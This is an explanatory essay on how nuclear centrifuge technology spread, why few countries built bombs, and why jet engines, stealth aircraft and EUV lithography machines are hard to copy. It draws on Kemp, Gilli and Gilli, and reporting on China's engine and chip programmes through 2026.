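Knowledge of centrifuges spread from person to person and then in print. When the Soviets sent the captured engineers home in 1956, West Germany hired two of them, and Dutch researchers learned the basic ideas from one at a conference. The United States brought another, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, to the University of Virginia to repeat his Soviet work, and then published his reports. In 1960, American officials realised that small, easily hidden centrifuge plants could help weapons spread, and they persuaded research programmes across the West to classify their work. By then libraries around the world had the reports, and within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes.

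A better method does not always turn up when followers want one. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, James Acton describes American research on enriching uranium with lasers, which its backers abandoned in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 the company that had run it also gave up on a rival Australian laser process as too expensive and turned to centrifuges. Nobody could have predicted from the physics alone that the centrifuge would remove the need for a giant plant and the laser would not, at least by 2003.

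### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

If a small plant is enough, export controls have much less to restrict. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) bases its case for this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on studies that the American and British governments once kept secret. Kemp also interviewed former technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

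He tells the same history in a chapter of Henry Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 collection on nuclear power and the spread of weapons. Of the 20 countries, 17 started with small, simple machines that export controls do little to restrict, and 14 reached, without foreign help, a level suitable for making weapons. Among the programmes with known dates, it took about two years on average to get a basic design ready for mass production. The early American and British teams managed it in about 15 months with no more than 15 technical staff, none of whom had relevant experience. Australia's independent programme was the slowest at almost six years, but its team never had more than six people.

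Kemp concludes that technology was a barrier at first but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, because the methods for making a simple centrifuge had not changed while ordinary manufacturing had improved nearly everywhere. He supports keeping export controls because they still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other routes to the bomb, and add to the difficulties of badly organised countries. But he thinks they can't stop a competent country that is willing to use a simple centrifuge, and that governments should put more of their effort into addressing the reasons countries want nuclear weapons.

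The published counts differ slightly. Kemp gives twenty countries in the article's abstract and in the chapter, but 21 programmes in an MIT News interview, *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) also gives 21. The most likely explanation is that one country had two programmes, although Kemp does not say so. Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives 13 countries that managed without outside help, one fewer than Kemp, perhaps because of a borderline case. For instance, Kemp treats the British programme as independent in the chapter, but also notes there that the United States deliberately passed centrifuge technology to Britain in 1960.

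Whether the right number is 13 or 14 hardly affects the argument, but two other features of the count matter more. Kemp describes all twenty countries as having successfully acquired centrifuges, though he concedes in a note that Libya's programme never succeeded. And the 14 countries that worked "without foreign assistance" had no help from foreign engineers and no shipments of parts, but they did not each invent the centrifuge independently. Almost all the programmes that came after the American reports used them as the starting point. So the study is good evidence that published knowledge was enough for countries with some engineers and workshops.

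The list also consists largely of countries with strong engineering traditions, such as Germany, Japan, Sweden, Italy and the Netherlands. Kemp plausibly reasons that today's developing countries have machine tools, computers and published research that 1960s Australia lacked, but applying the result to them goes well beyond most of the cases. The list probably omits countries that tried quietly and gave up, much as Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags omit countries that never adopted a technology.

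### Weak management and the supplier networks

Other writers think Kemp understates how hard it is for a poor country to succeed. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a summary in the American government's archive of energy research, describes Pakistan, Iran and North Korea as countries that couldn't make centrifuges on their own and turned to foreign suppliers instead. Kemp accepts that Pakistan and Iran used foreign suppliers but not that they had to. Both had programmes before any foreign help arrived, and he thinks these would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Nobody can test this, because both countries soon received help. The strongest support for Kemp's view is that India, whose industrial base was fairly similar to Pakistan's, developed centrifuges without such help.

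Both sides see problems with the designs A.Q. Khan stole, the incomplete plans cited earlier as an example of missing tacit knowledge. Kemp thinks they slowed Pakistan down. They were for an advanced machine that was hard to run, and Pakistan took about six years to get its version working, while the independent programmes took two on average. Montgomery adds that Urenco had already abandoned the design when Khan stole it. Pakistan had been working on a simpler machine, and switching to Khan's forced it to change all its enrichment plans. Rivalry between Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes caused further delay, and Khan had almost no supervision.

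Montgomery also argues that Khan's network on balance helped efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. All its customers used the same parts, so orders for them became a warning sign. British and American intelligence agencies infiltrated the network, and in 2003 they tracked centrifuge parts from the factory and intercepted the ship carrying them to Libya. Libya then gave up its programme. Investigators' knowledge of the machines also helped with the sabotage of Iran's plants, including the Stuxnet computer virus.

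This is persuasive for Libya, partly so for Iran, and much less so for Pakistan, whose first nuclear weapons used uranium from Khan's plant. The warnings also worked slowly. Libya's programme went unnoticed for about 16 years, although much of the intelligence that the United States did collect on it concerned the country's purchases. In a talk summarised by the Wilson Center, Jeffrey Lewis blames the belief among most Western experts, until the mid-1990s, that centrifuges were too complex for such countries. If he is right, the assumption that enrichment needed a major industrial power persisted after centrifuges had superseded diffusion plants, and helped to hide centrifuge programmes.

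Supplier networks could also speed up a programme when they included experienced engineers who gave hands-on help instead of selling drawings. Kemp singles out Iraq and South Africa, where German engineers did this. Iraq began its covert centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and floundered until the Germans arrived. Wood and colleagues report that it had a working machine under test in the days before the Gulf War began in January 1991. The war and the UN inspectors who followed ended the programme, so Iraq's failure to build a centrifuge plant is not evidence that a badly run country could never have built one. Libya is a clearer failure, which Kemp attributes to the country's inability to organise a stable development programme, with or without Khan.

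In *The threat of nuclear proliferation*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans reports that every dedicated bomb project begun before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Later projects were slower and failed more often, though they could draw on decades of published physics and better machine tools. If technical difficulty had decided the outcome, the later projects should have done better. Hymans blames mismanagement by leaders who meddled in the scientists' work, set absurd deadlines and promoted people for loyalty.

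Part of the change is probably due to which countries were still trying. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and other countries with capable scientific institutions ran the early projects. After 1970 most well-run industrial countries had decided against the bomb, and those still pursuing it included Iraq and Libya. Kemp's and Hymans's results can both be true, because Kemp mostly studied who could make a centrifuge, and counted many civil programmes in Europe and Japan as successes, while Hymans studied who finished a bomb. The centrifuge removed the need for an enormous plant, but a government still had to keep a team of competent engineers working on one project for years.

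Engineers and functioning institutions are also scarce in poor dictatorships, but no foreign government can withhold them as it can withhold ore. Outsiders can at most make the work harder by cutting off the purchases that weak institutions rely on.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

If the technical barrier had been the main one, its fall should have produced a wave of new nuclear powers, and experts expected one. The scholar Moeed Yusuf surveyed forecasts from 1949 to 1964 and found that the great majority treated further spread as inevitable, according to an Asterisk article by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear policy at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet resisted making a bomb once it was physically able to. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear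 weapons by the 1970s.

Kennedy was drawing on a secret study by his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, that was more careful than the speech. It named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel secretly built one in 1967, and India tested one in 1974, a year after the forecast period ended. South Africa built six weapons, then dismantled them around the end of the 1980s. The other four countries never built any. According to Knox and Squassoni (2021), the Defense Department's analysts did consider that legal restrictions, moral pressure and a lack of military need might hold countries back. The study's main error was underestimating how strong those reasons would become. McNamara also expected the cost of a weapon to fall by a factor of two to five, after which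 many more countries might follow.

Nine countries have the bomb today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. All nine are on Kemp's list of twenty countries with centrifuges, as is South Africa. The other ten worked on centrifuges but have never had a nuclear weapon: Australia, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Iraq, Italy, Japan, Libya, the Netherlands and Sweden. War, pressure or mismanagement stopped Iraq and Libya, and Iran's case is unresolved. The remaining seven could almost certainly have gone further toward a bomb but did not. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge.

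So the means of making a bomb spread much further than the bomb itself. Several things held countries back, and they reinforced one another.

The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, which gave them less reason to want their own nuclear weapons, and it made clear that the promise depended on their not acquiring them. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance. American pressure could work quickly on countries that relied on the United States for their survival, as it did when Washington pushed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon weapons programmes in the 1970s and later. It did not work on Pakistan, which had no such guarantee against India and had seen India test a bomb in 1974.

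The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries promise one another to stay out of a nuclear arms race. Members without weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. The five countries that had already tested weapons agreed not to pass the technology on, though France and China did not join until the 1990s. Robichaud compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence — more signal than barrier." After India's test, exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on what to sell and under what conditions, and the treaty's membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975. It now has about 190 members.

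Inspectors often missed what countries hid from them. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites, and the programme's discovery in 1991 led the agency to draw up stricter rules, which some 140 countries have accepted. Inspection was still useful because a country with no secret programme could show its neighbours that it had none, which gave them less reason to start one.

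Some governments used force, with mixed results. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Syria did not revive its programme, probably because North Korea had supplied the reactor and Syria could not rebuild it alone. Kemp thinks the 1981 raid made Iraq more determined and pushed it towards a centrifuge programme, which nobody detected until after the Gulf War.

Many countries also decided they had little use for the bomb. Nuclear weapons are expensive and invite sanctions, and a small country that builds one may become a target. Robichaud thinks the main reason there are so few nuclear powers is that the great majority of governments made this judgement. He adds that a taboo against using the weapons, which grew out of the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, made them less attractive to own. Kemp agrees that most countries seem satisfied with being able to build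 a bomb if they ever need one.

It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from each cause. Sweden, for example, gave up its weapons plans as the treaty was being negotiated, but its military had already begun to doubt that the bomb was worth the money. Even if politics played a large role, the controls could still have helped. For the first two decades, when enrichment took a plant like Oak Ridge, few countries could have built a uranium bomb even if they had wanted to, and the most common alternative, a reactor, was hard to hide. Governments used that time to build the alliances and agree on the treaty. If cheap centrifuges had been available to everyone in 1946, they might have had to do this when twenty countries already had the bomb.

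No government has openly sold a complete nuclear weapon the way firms sell airliners, so nearly every country that wanted one has had to build it. The closest exceptions were Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and gave them up in return for economic aid and security assurances. More countries have learned to produce the fissile material for a bomb than have chosen to own one.

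### Iran's unfinished case

Iran has had a centrifuge programme for about four decades and is not known to have built a bomb. It received its first blueprints and parts from Khan's network in 1987, and its plant at Natanz became public only in 2002. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped work on weapon design in 2003, mainly because of international pressure, but Iran kept building centrifuges. Iran has always said that the programme is peaceful, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows countries to enrich uranium for reactors.

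A centrifuge programme is hard to stop by agreement because a government can reasonably call it insurance against a foreign supplier cutting it off, even though the same plant could also make material for bombs. Buying enriched uranium abroad is usually cheaper than making it, but Wood and colleagues calculate that even paying three times the market price would add less than 10 percent to the cost of nuclear power.

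In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits one after another, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, far beyond what power reactors use. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of this material just before Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States joined the attack and bombed the main enrichment plants. After the attacks, Iran restricted inspections, and at the end of 2025 the IAEA still could not confirm where the material was or how much had survived.

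Iran has the ore, the engineers and long practice in building its own machines, so no foreign supplier can end its programme by refusing to sell. Israel and the United States tried to set the programme back by destroying what Iran had built, and Israel also killed a number of Iran's nuclear scientists. Kemp warned in 2014 that bombing was unlikely to eliminate a home-grown programme unless it also killed most of the engineers who knew how to rebuild it.

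## Why are jet engines and stealth aircraft hard to copy?

A country that can't build a good gas centrifuge can build crude ones and run more of them. It can't make up for inferior fighter aircraft in the same way, because a fighter with a weak engine, or one that shows up a little sooner on radar, may lose to the aircraft its makers were trying to match.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli of the NATO Defense College and his brother Mauro, of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, draw on cases like these to argue that the advantage of backwardness no longer applies to the most advanced weapons. In their view, weapons have grown complex fast enough to cancel the help that followers get from globalisation and computer hacking, which other scholars expected to make copying easier than ever.

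### How complexity raises the cost of copying

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new part can interfere with the others. If any two parts could clash, engineers would have to check about 45,000 pairs in an aircraft with 300 parts and about 45 billion in one with 300,000. Most parts never affect one another, so the real number is far smaller, but it still grows faster than the number of parts. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 Phantom of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

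All this makes the industry harder to enter. In the First World War, car makers built aircraft with their existing workers and machines, and Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian industry no longer gives a country this head start, because military engines need machine tools more precise than any commercial firm uses.

The Soviet Union had this problem with submarine propellers. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American navy officer, helped it learn how the United States made quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. In the early 1980s it got the rare machines it needed through one secret sale by a Toshiba subsidiary in Japan. The machines had Norwegian controllers, and the sale broke Western export rules.

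No single sale can transfer the knowledge spread across a large organisation. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth aircraft to enter service, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A defector from a project that size can take only a small part of its knowledge. Even the original organisation can lose knowledge. When the American government tried to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, it found that it had kept few records and that almost everyone who knew the process had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

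China has tried harder than any other country to get around this difficulty by theft. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. A Chinese businessman, Su Bin, later pleaded guilty to helping steal data on American military aircraft. *Stolen Secrets*, in The National Interest, sets out the case for a direct link to the J-20, China's first stealth fighter, based on Su's correspondence and the timing of changes to the design. People in the Pentagon and the aviation industry still dispute that link.

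Mauro Gilli thinks stolen designs are better than none. But he told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that the designs may be out of date and may not explain how the parts fit together or how to make a particular material.

The brothers try to estimate how much the theft saved by comparing the price of a J-20, estimated at $100 million to $120 million, with that of an F-22, estimated at $143 million. They put the saving at 14 to 20 percent, although these figures give 16 to 30 percent. I would not rely on either range, because an aircraft's price mostly reflects the cost of building it, and stolen designs save money mainly on research.

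### The Dreadnought and the F-22

To test the argument, Gilli and Gilli compare two rising powers that each tried to match the best weapon of their day.

In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience with modern warships. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran its naval programme, had also held back work on turbines because larger ships would strain his budget. Germany still caught up within three to five years. By 1910 or 1911 German firms were making turbines as good as British ones. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches from a British maker. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

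China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned the J-20 in 2017. Gilli and Gilli argue that it was still inferior to the F-22 after twenty years of effort. Radar could pick up features at its sides and rear, and the small extra wings at its front made it easier to detect head-on. Its engines were also too weak for supercruise, which means staying above the speed of sound without burning extra fuel in the exhaust.

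Historians could count hits after a battle in the German case, but no J-20 has fought an F-22, so the Chinese case depends on photographs, press reports and anonymous sources. The German lag also starts when the British ship appeared, whereas the Chinese lag starts with China's own programme. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff 2021) instead counts from the F-22's entry into service in 2005 and gets a lag of 12 years. That is still much longer than Germany's, and the J-20 was worse than the F-22.

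I think the larger difficulty is that the followers differed as much as the weapons. Germany had some of the world's best steel and chemical firms, and it applied Krupp's knowledge of armour directly to its ships. China in the 1990s had built only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Cliff also reports that China's previous fighter, the J-10, became operational 27 years after the comparable American F-16. The next generation was more complex, yet China's lag fell to 12 years. Complexity may well lengthen a lag, but a follower that learns quickly can shorten it by more.

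Stealth aircraft are hard to copy even though the physics was never much of a secret. A Soviet physicist published an explanation of how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, and Russian and Chinese specialists examined the wreckage of an F-117 that Serbia shot down in 1999. But three screw heads sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch were enough to make the F-117 lose its stealth. Its shape also made it so unstable that it could not fly without software making constant tiny corrections, and that software drew on more than twenty years of earlier work.

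### What a captured turbine blade leaves out

A jet engine burns fuel in compressed air and drives the hot gas through a turbine, a wheel of blades that turns the compressor at the front. Hotter gas gives more thrust for the same size of engine. The gas reaches the turbine at roughly 1,600 to 1,700 °C in engines of the F-22's generation, and at higher temperatures in newer ones, but the nickel alloys in the blades start to melt at about 1,300 °C. Each blade fits in one hand, but the wheel turns more than 10,000 times a minute, so the force pulling the blade outwards equals a weight of several tonnes.

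Cooling keeps the blade from melting. Air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside it and out through tiny holes, leaving a cooler film over the surface, and a thin ceramic coating keeps out more heat. The hot metal still stretches slowly under load. At these temperatures, ordinary metal gives way most easily at the boundaries between its many small crystals, so engine makers cast the blade as a single crystal.

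The foundry first makes a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels. It moulds wax around the core in the shape of the blade, coats the wax with layers of ceramic to form a mould, and melts the wax out. It then pours molten alloy into the empty space under vacuum. The mould stands on a water-cooled plate, and a machine lowers it slowly out of the furnace so that the metal freezes from the bottom up. Many crystals start to grow at the plate, but a corkscrew-shaped passage just above lets only one through, and it grows to fill the whole blade. The foundry then dissolves the core, heats the blade for hours close to its melting point to even out the alloy, and drills the cooling holes. If the mould comes down too fast, or a speck of ceramic breaks off inside it, stray crystals form and the foundry has to scrap the blade.

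A laboratory with a captured blade can measure the mix of metals, X-ray the channels and find the crystal's orientation. It can't determine how fast the mould left the furnace, or the recipe for a core that survives molten metal but dissolves afterwards. Heat treatment removes much of the evidence of how the metal froze. The laboratory also can't learn from a good blade why others failed. An imitator has to learn this by casting blades, cutting them open and running them in engines until they break. Mauro Gilli lists casting impurities and variations in cooling-hole diameter among the tiny errors that can have catastrophic results.

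Turbine blades need some scarce inputs. Many of the best alloys contain a few percent rhenium, and the world produces only some tens of tonnes of it a year, though China produces some itself. The furnaces are specialised, but firms in several countries make them. These inputs add to the cost of the blades, whereas a shortage of people who know the process can stop the work.

### China's engines

China relied on Russian fighter engines while it worked on two of its own, the WS-10 and the more powerful WS-15.

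| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1975 | Britain agrees to let China build the Rolls-Royce Spey engine. Chinese factories need until the early 2000s to make all of it themselves. |
| Mid-1980s | Work begins on the WS-10. |
| 1990s | China buys Russian Su-27 fighters with AL-31 engines, then builds the aircraft under licence. Work begins on the WS-15. |
| About 2010 | The WS-10 enters regular service in the J-11B, a Chinese version of the Su-27. |
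| 2011 | The J-20 makes its first flight, with Russian engines. |
| 2015 | A WS-15 explodes during a ground test. |
| 2018 | Three of the four J-20s at the Zhuhai air show use Russian engines. |
| 2021 | China shows the J-20 with Chinese engines at Zhuhai. |
| 2023 | A J-20 reportedly flies with two WS-15s. |
| December 2026 | J-20As, the upgraded model, rehearse for Zhuhai with WS-10 engines. |

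The Spey is the best evidence that a lack of documents was not the main obstacle, because China had the maker's permission and help and still took more than 25 years. The WS-10 also took about 25 years to reach regular service and was unreliable when it did. Gilli and Gilli report that the Chinese engines in the J-11 at one point needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's engines. Between 2010 and 2015, China spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine.

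### The replies to Gilli and Gilli

Robert Farley, an American scholar of military affairs, objected that China may trail the United States in stealth but leads everyone else. The brothers replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little in a contest between stealth and detection, where a small flaw is enough to reveal an aircraft. This is a fair point about air combat against the United States, but it matters less to Taiwan or India, which would face the J-20 without F-22s of their own. Toner's distinction between a moving frontier and a fixed level of capability applies here too, because China can reach a level that worries its neighbours long before it reaches the frontier.

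Mauro Gilli argued that some production skills take years of practice, however much a government wants them. He was responding to the many political scientists who had told him and his brother that a government with enough will can acquire the technology it wants. He cited China's best engine, which still blew up on the test stand after extensive work and spending.

Gilli and Gilli quote Michael Horowitz among the scholars who think military hardware is easy to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019), which also includes the brothers' answer. Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is largely compatible with the brothers' argument, because it is mostly about who can adopt a weapon, while theirs is about who can build it. For example, the nearly twenty countries that have bought or ordered the F-35 have to train pilots and rewrite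 tactics, but they don't have to design the engine.

### The prediction against 2025 and 2026

Gilli and Gilli predicted that China could not catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time, not that it would fail, and they cited experts who saw poor near-term prospects for its engines. Forecasts that China would take far longer than it did to field stealth aircraft had already failed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo*, the American defence secretary Robert Gates said in 2009 that China would have no stealth aircraft in 2020 and a few hundred in 2025. He was wrong about 2020 and roughly right about 2025. Cheung (2011), in *The J-20 Fighter Aircraft and the State of China's Defense Science, Technology*, estimated that the J-20 would take another five to ten years to enter service, and it took less than seven.

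China no longer depends on Russia for the J-20's engines, but it has not clearly matched the F-22's. The two J-20As that had appeared at Zhuhai by 4 December 2026 had WS-10 engines, which observers recognised from the nozzles (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). The strongest WS-10s reportedly produce 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, and the WS-15 is meant to reach 40,000. The WS-15's maker announced in March 2023 that series production had begun, according to the trade publication Defense Magazine (*Chinese J-20 Stealth Fighter Completes Key WS-15 Engine Flight*), but nobody outside China knows how many are in service. The use of WS-10s at Zhuhai suggests that China is either still having trouble with the WS-15 or satisfied with the WS-10.

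*China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A* (Li, 2026) quotes a commentator on Chinese state television who credited the domestic engines with sustained supersonic cruise, or supercruise. Newdick treats supercruise as a capability the WS-15 is supposed to provide, and I know of no independent confirmation that the J-20 has it with the WS-10. Reliability may also still be a problem. According to an analyst quoted in *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Peck, 2026), engine trouble limits how often J-10s and J-20s can fly.

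China has moved faster with airframes. It paraded a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, in September 2025, ten years after the F-35 entered service. In December 2024 it began flying two next-generation tailless fighters, the J-36 and J-50, which the Pentagon expects in service by 2035, according to Air Data News. CAPSS (2025), an Indian air-power institute, thinks China could field such a fighter before the United States and that observers had underestimated its ability to produce new designs. These flights show that China can design new shapes, but coatings and engine life are harder to judge from photographs.

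Sceptics doubt that China has matched American stealth aircraft. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) puts the radar signature of the J-20, China's stealth fighter, at perhaps that of a Super Hornet, an ordinary American fighter. This is an outsider's guess, since any good measurements are secret. It is easier to verify that China had no stealth bomber in service by mid-2025, 28 years after the American B-2 became operational.

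The C919, China's first large modern airliner, entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture of America's General Electric and France's Safran. In 2025, during a dispute over Chinese restrictions on rare-earth minerals, the United States suspended engine exports for the C919 for about a month. China had no certified replacement. Its own engine for the aircraft, the CJ-1000A, was still in testing, nine years after the CFM engine family used on the C919 had entered service. An airline engine has to run for thousands of hours between overhauls and satisfy a safety regulator, so a country may be able to make an adequate fighter engine well before it can make an airline engine.

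Reusable rockets show a similar delay, though there is much less hardware to withhold. SpaceX first landed an orbital rocket's booster in December 2015, on camera, and engineers had already published much of the mathematics for guiding such a landing. In December 2025, two Chinese rockets, the private firm LandSpace's Zhuque-3 and the state-built Long March 12A, reached orbit, but both lost their boosters while trying to land them. China started late because it opened its launch industry to private firms only in 2014. But Blue Origin, an American company funded by Jeff Bezos, also didn't land an orbital booster until November 2025. It faced no export controls, so money and access to American suppliers were evidently not enough to make it quick.

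| Capability | Leader | China | Lag in years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter of the F-16's generation | F-16, 1979 | J-10, 2006 | 27 | Independent analyst |
| Stealth fighter | F-22, 2005 | J-20, 2017 | 12 | Official date; outsiders doubt that it is equal |
| Second stealth fighter | F-35, 2015 | J-35A, 2025 | 10 | Official parade; performance unverified |
| Fighter engine with supercruise | F-22's engine, 2005 | WS-15, not confirmed in regular service by December 2026 | 21 or more | Maker's claims and independent photographs |
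| Stealth bomber | B-2, 1997 | None in service by mid-2025 | 28 or more | Outside observers |
| Airliner engine | CFM's LEAP, 2016 | CJ-1000A, in testing in 2025 | 9 or more | Company and official statements |
| Landing an orbital booster | Falcon 9, 2015 | Two failed attempts in December 2025 | 10 or more | Company and official statements |

The lags for fighters measure the time until an aircraft entered service. Most of these aircraft are still not as good as the American one, so the lags would be longer if measured until the aircraft were equally good.

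### Skill, money and machines

Lack of practice explains these lags better than lack of money or equipment. China had billions of dollars, a licence for a British engine, Russian engines to take apart, stolen American designs and machine tools from abroad, and it still took decades. The United States had everything needed to build the F-22 except a running production line, and in 2017 its air force estimated that restarting production after a six-year gap would cost about $10 billion.

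China seems to have built its own skills mostly through hands-on work. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, identifies foreign investment as the largest source of technology transfer, because foreign companies passed on skills when they set up there. Governments can ban the export of a machine much more easily than they can take back what thousands of workers have learned in a joint factory.

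Money still matters because testing is expensive and a follower has to keep funding the work through failures. India began developing the Kaveri fighter engine in 1986, about when China began the WS-10, but spent a small fraction as much. It also lacked facilities for high-altitude engine tests, so it sent the Kaveri to Russia for them. India builds Russian RD-33 engines at home, which gave its technicians experience in assembly and repair, but it does not own the design, according to Air Power Asia's *Why China Pulled Ahead of India in Fighter Jet Engine Race* (2026).

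The lag in engines ends for a country that keeps building and testing them, as it has for China with the WS-10. Forty years after India started work on the Kaveri engine, its engineers are preparing a simpler version, mainly for drones. The Tejas, the aircraft the Kaveri was meant for, uses American engines, and late deliveries have delayed production of the fighter.

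## Can a country cut off from ASML build its own lithography machines?

China can now build an older type of lithography machine in small numbers. It has also built one machine of the newest type, EUV, but Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that it had not yet made a working chip. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Like jet engines, these machines take years of practice to build. Governments can also withhold them, because a single firm makes them and each weighs about 180 tonnes.

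### How light prints a chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The chipmaker covers the wafer with a layer of material, such as a metal, and then with a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and optics shrink the pattern onto the wafer. Once developed, the chemical protects only some parts of the layer, and gases etch away the rest. The chipmaker repeats these steps for every layer, which takes up to six months. The machine must align each pattern with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

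The optics limit how fine the pattern can be. ASML's *Strategic report*, from its 2025 annual report, gives the standard formula:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the width of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects sharpness, and in a single exposure it can't go below 0.25.

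Shorter wavelengths therefore print finer detail. When ASML started in 1984, the industry used mercury lamps with a wavelength of 436 nanometres. It later moved to 365 nanometres and then to the deep ultraviolet (DUV) lasers that still print most layers of most chips, at 248 and 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines hold a thin film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. Engineers call this immersion. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard EUV machine has an NA of 0.33. With k₁ at 0.3 for both:

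Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 = 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = 12 nanometres

### What EUV adds

No lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so ASML makes it from tin. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 30 millionths of a metre across, into a vacuum at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens a droplet into a disc, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that is far hotter than the surface of the sun and gives off the light. ASML repeats this about 50,000 times a second, so the droplets are only 1.4 millimetres apart. Tin splashing around the chamber was one of the problems that kept EUV out of factories for years, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*.

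Air and glass absorb EUV light, so its whole path has to be in a vacuum, and the machines have to use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss, a German optics company, supplies all the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines and takes months to make each one. If a mirror were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be less than a millimetre high.

Small flaws in the mirrors matter because the light reflects off each mirror in turn. Even a good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so after ten mirrors 2.8 percent is left. If each mirror reflected 65 percent, only 1.3 percent would be left, and the machine would need a light source about twice as powerful to work at the same speed.

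ASML reportedly makes only about 15 percent of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in-house. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) puts the totals at 100,000 parts and 5,000 suppliers. The laser comes from Trumpf in Germany, and Cymer, a California company that ASML bought, developed the light source. A finished machine travels in 40 containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so nobody is likely to smuggle a new one.

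A country that stole every ASML drawing would still need hundreds of firms able to make the parts, just as it would have with the Oak Ridge drawings.

### From several makers to one

Lithography technology once spread from the United States to Japan. American firms led the industry in the 1970s, and in 1978 one of them, GCA, introduced the first commercial stepper, a machine that exposes a wafer one small area at a time. Nikon was selling its own stepper within about two years and outselling GCA by the mid-1980s. Nikon and Canon were Japanese camera companies that already made excellent lenses. The Japanese government had supported their move into chipmaking, and chipmakers found that their machines broke down less often than GCA's. The two companies led worldwide sales in the mid-1990s. ASML bought the last American supplier, SVG, in 2001.

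The science behind EUV was public too. Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images at a conference in 1986, but his audience doubted them. That year, reviewers for the American government rejected a similar idea from Bell Laboratories, arguing that chips would never need features as small as 100 nanometres. By the late 1990s, the United States, Japan and Europe each had a research consortium, and the three met every year to share results.

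Three causes then reduced the field to one supplier: the bill, the time it took and, to a lesser extent, American policy.

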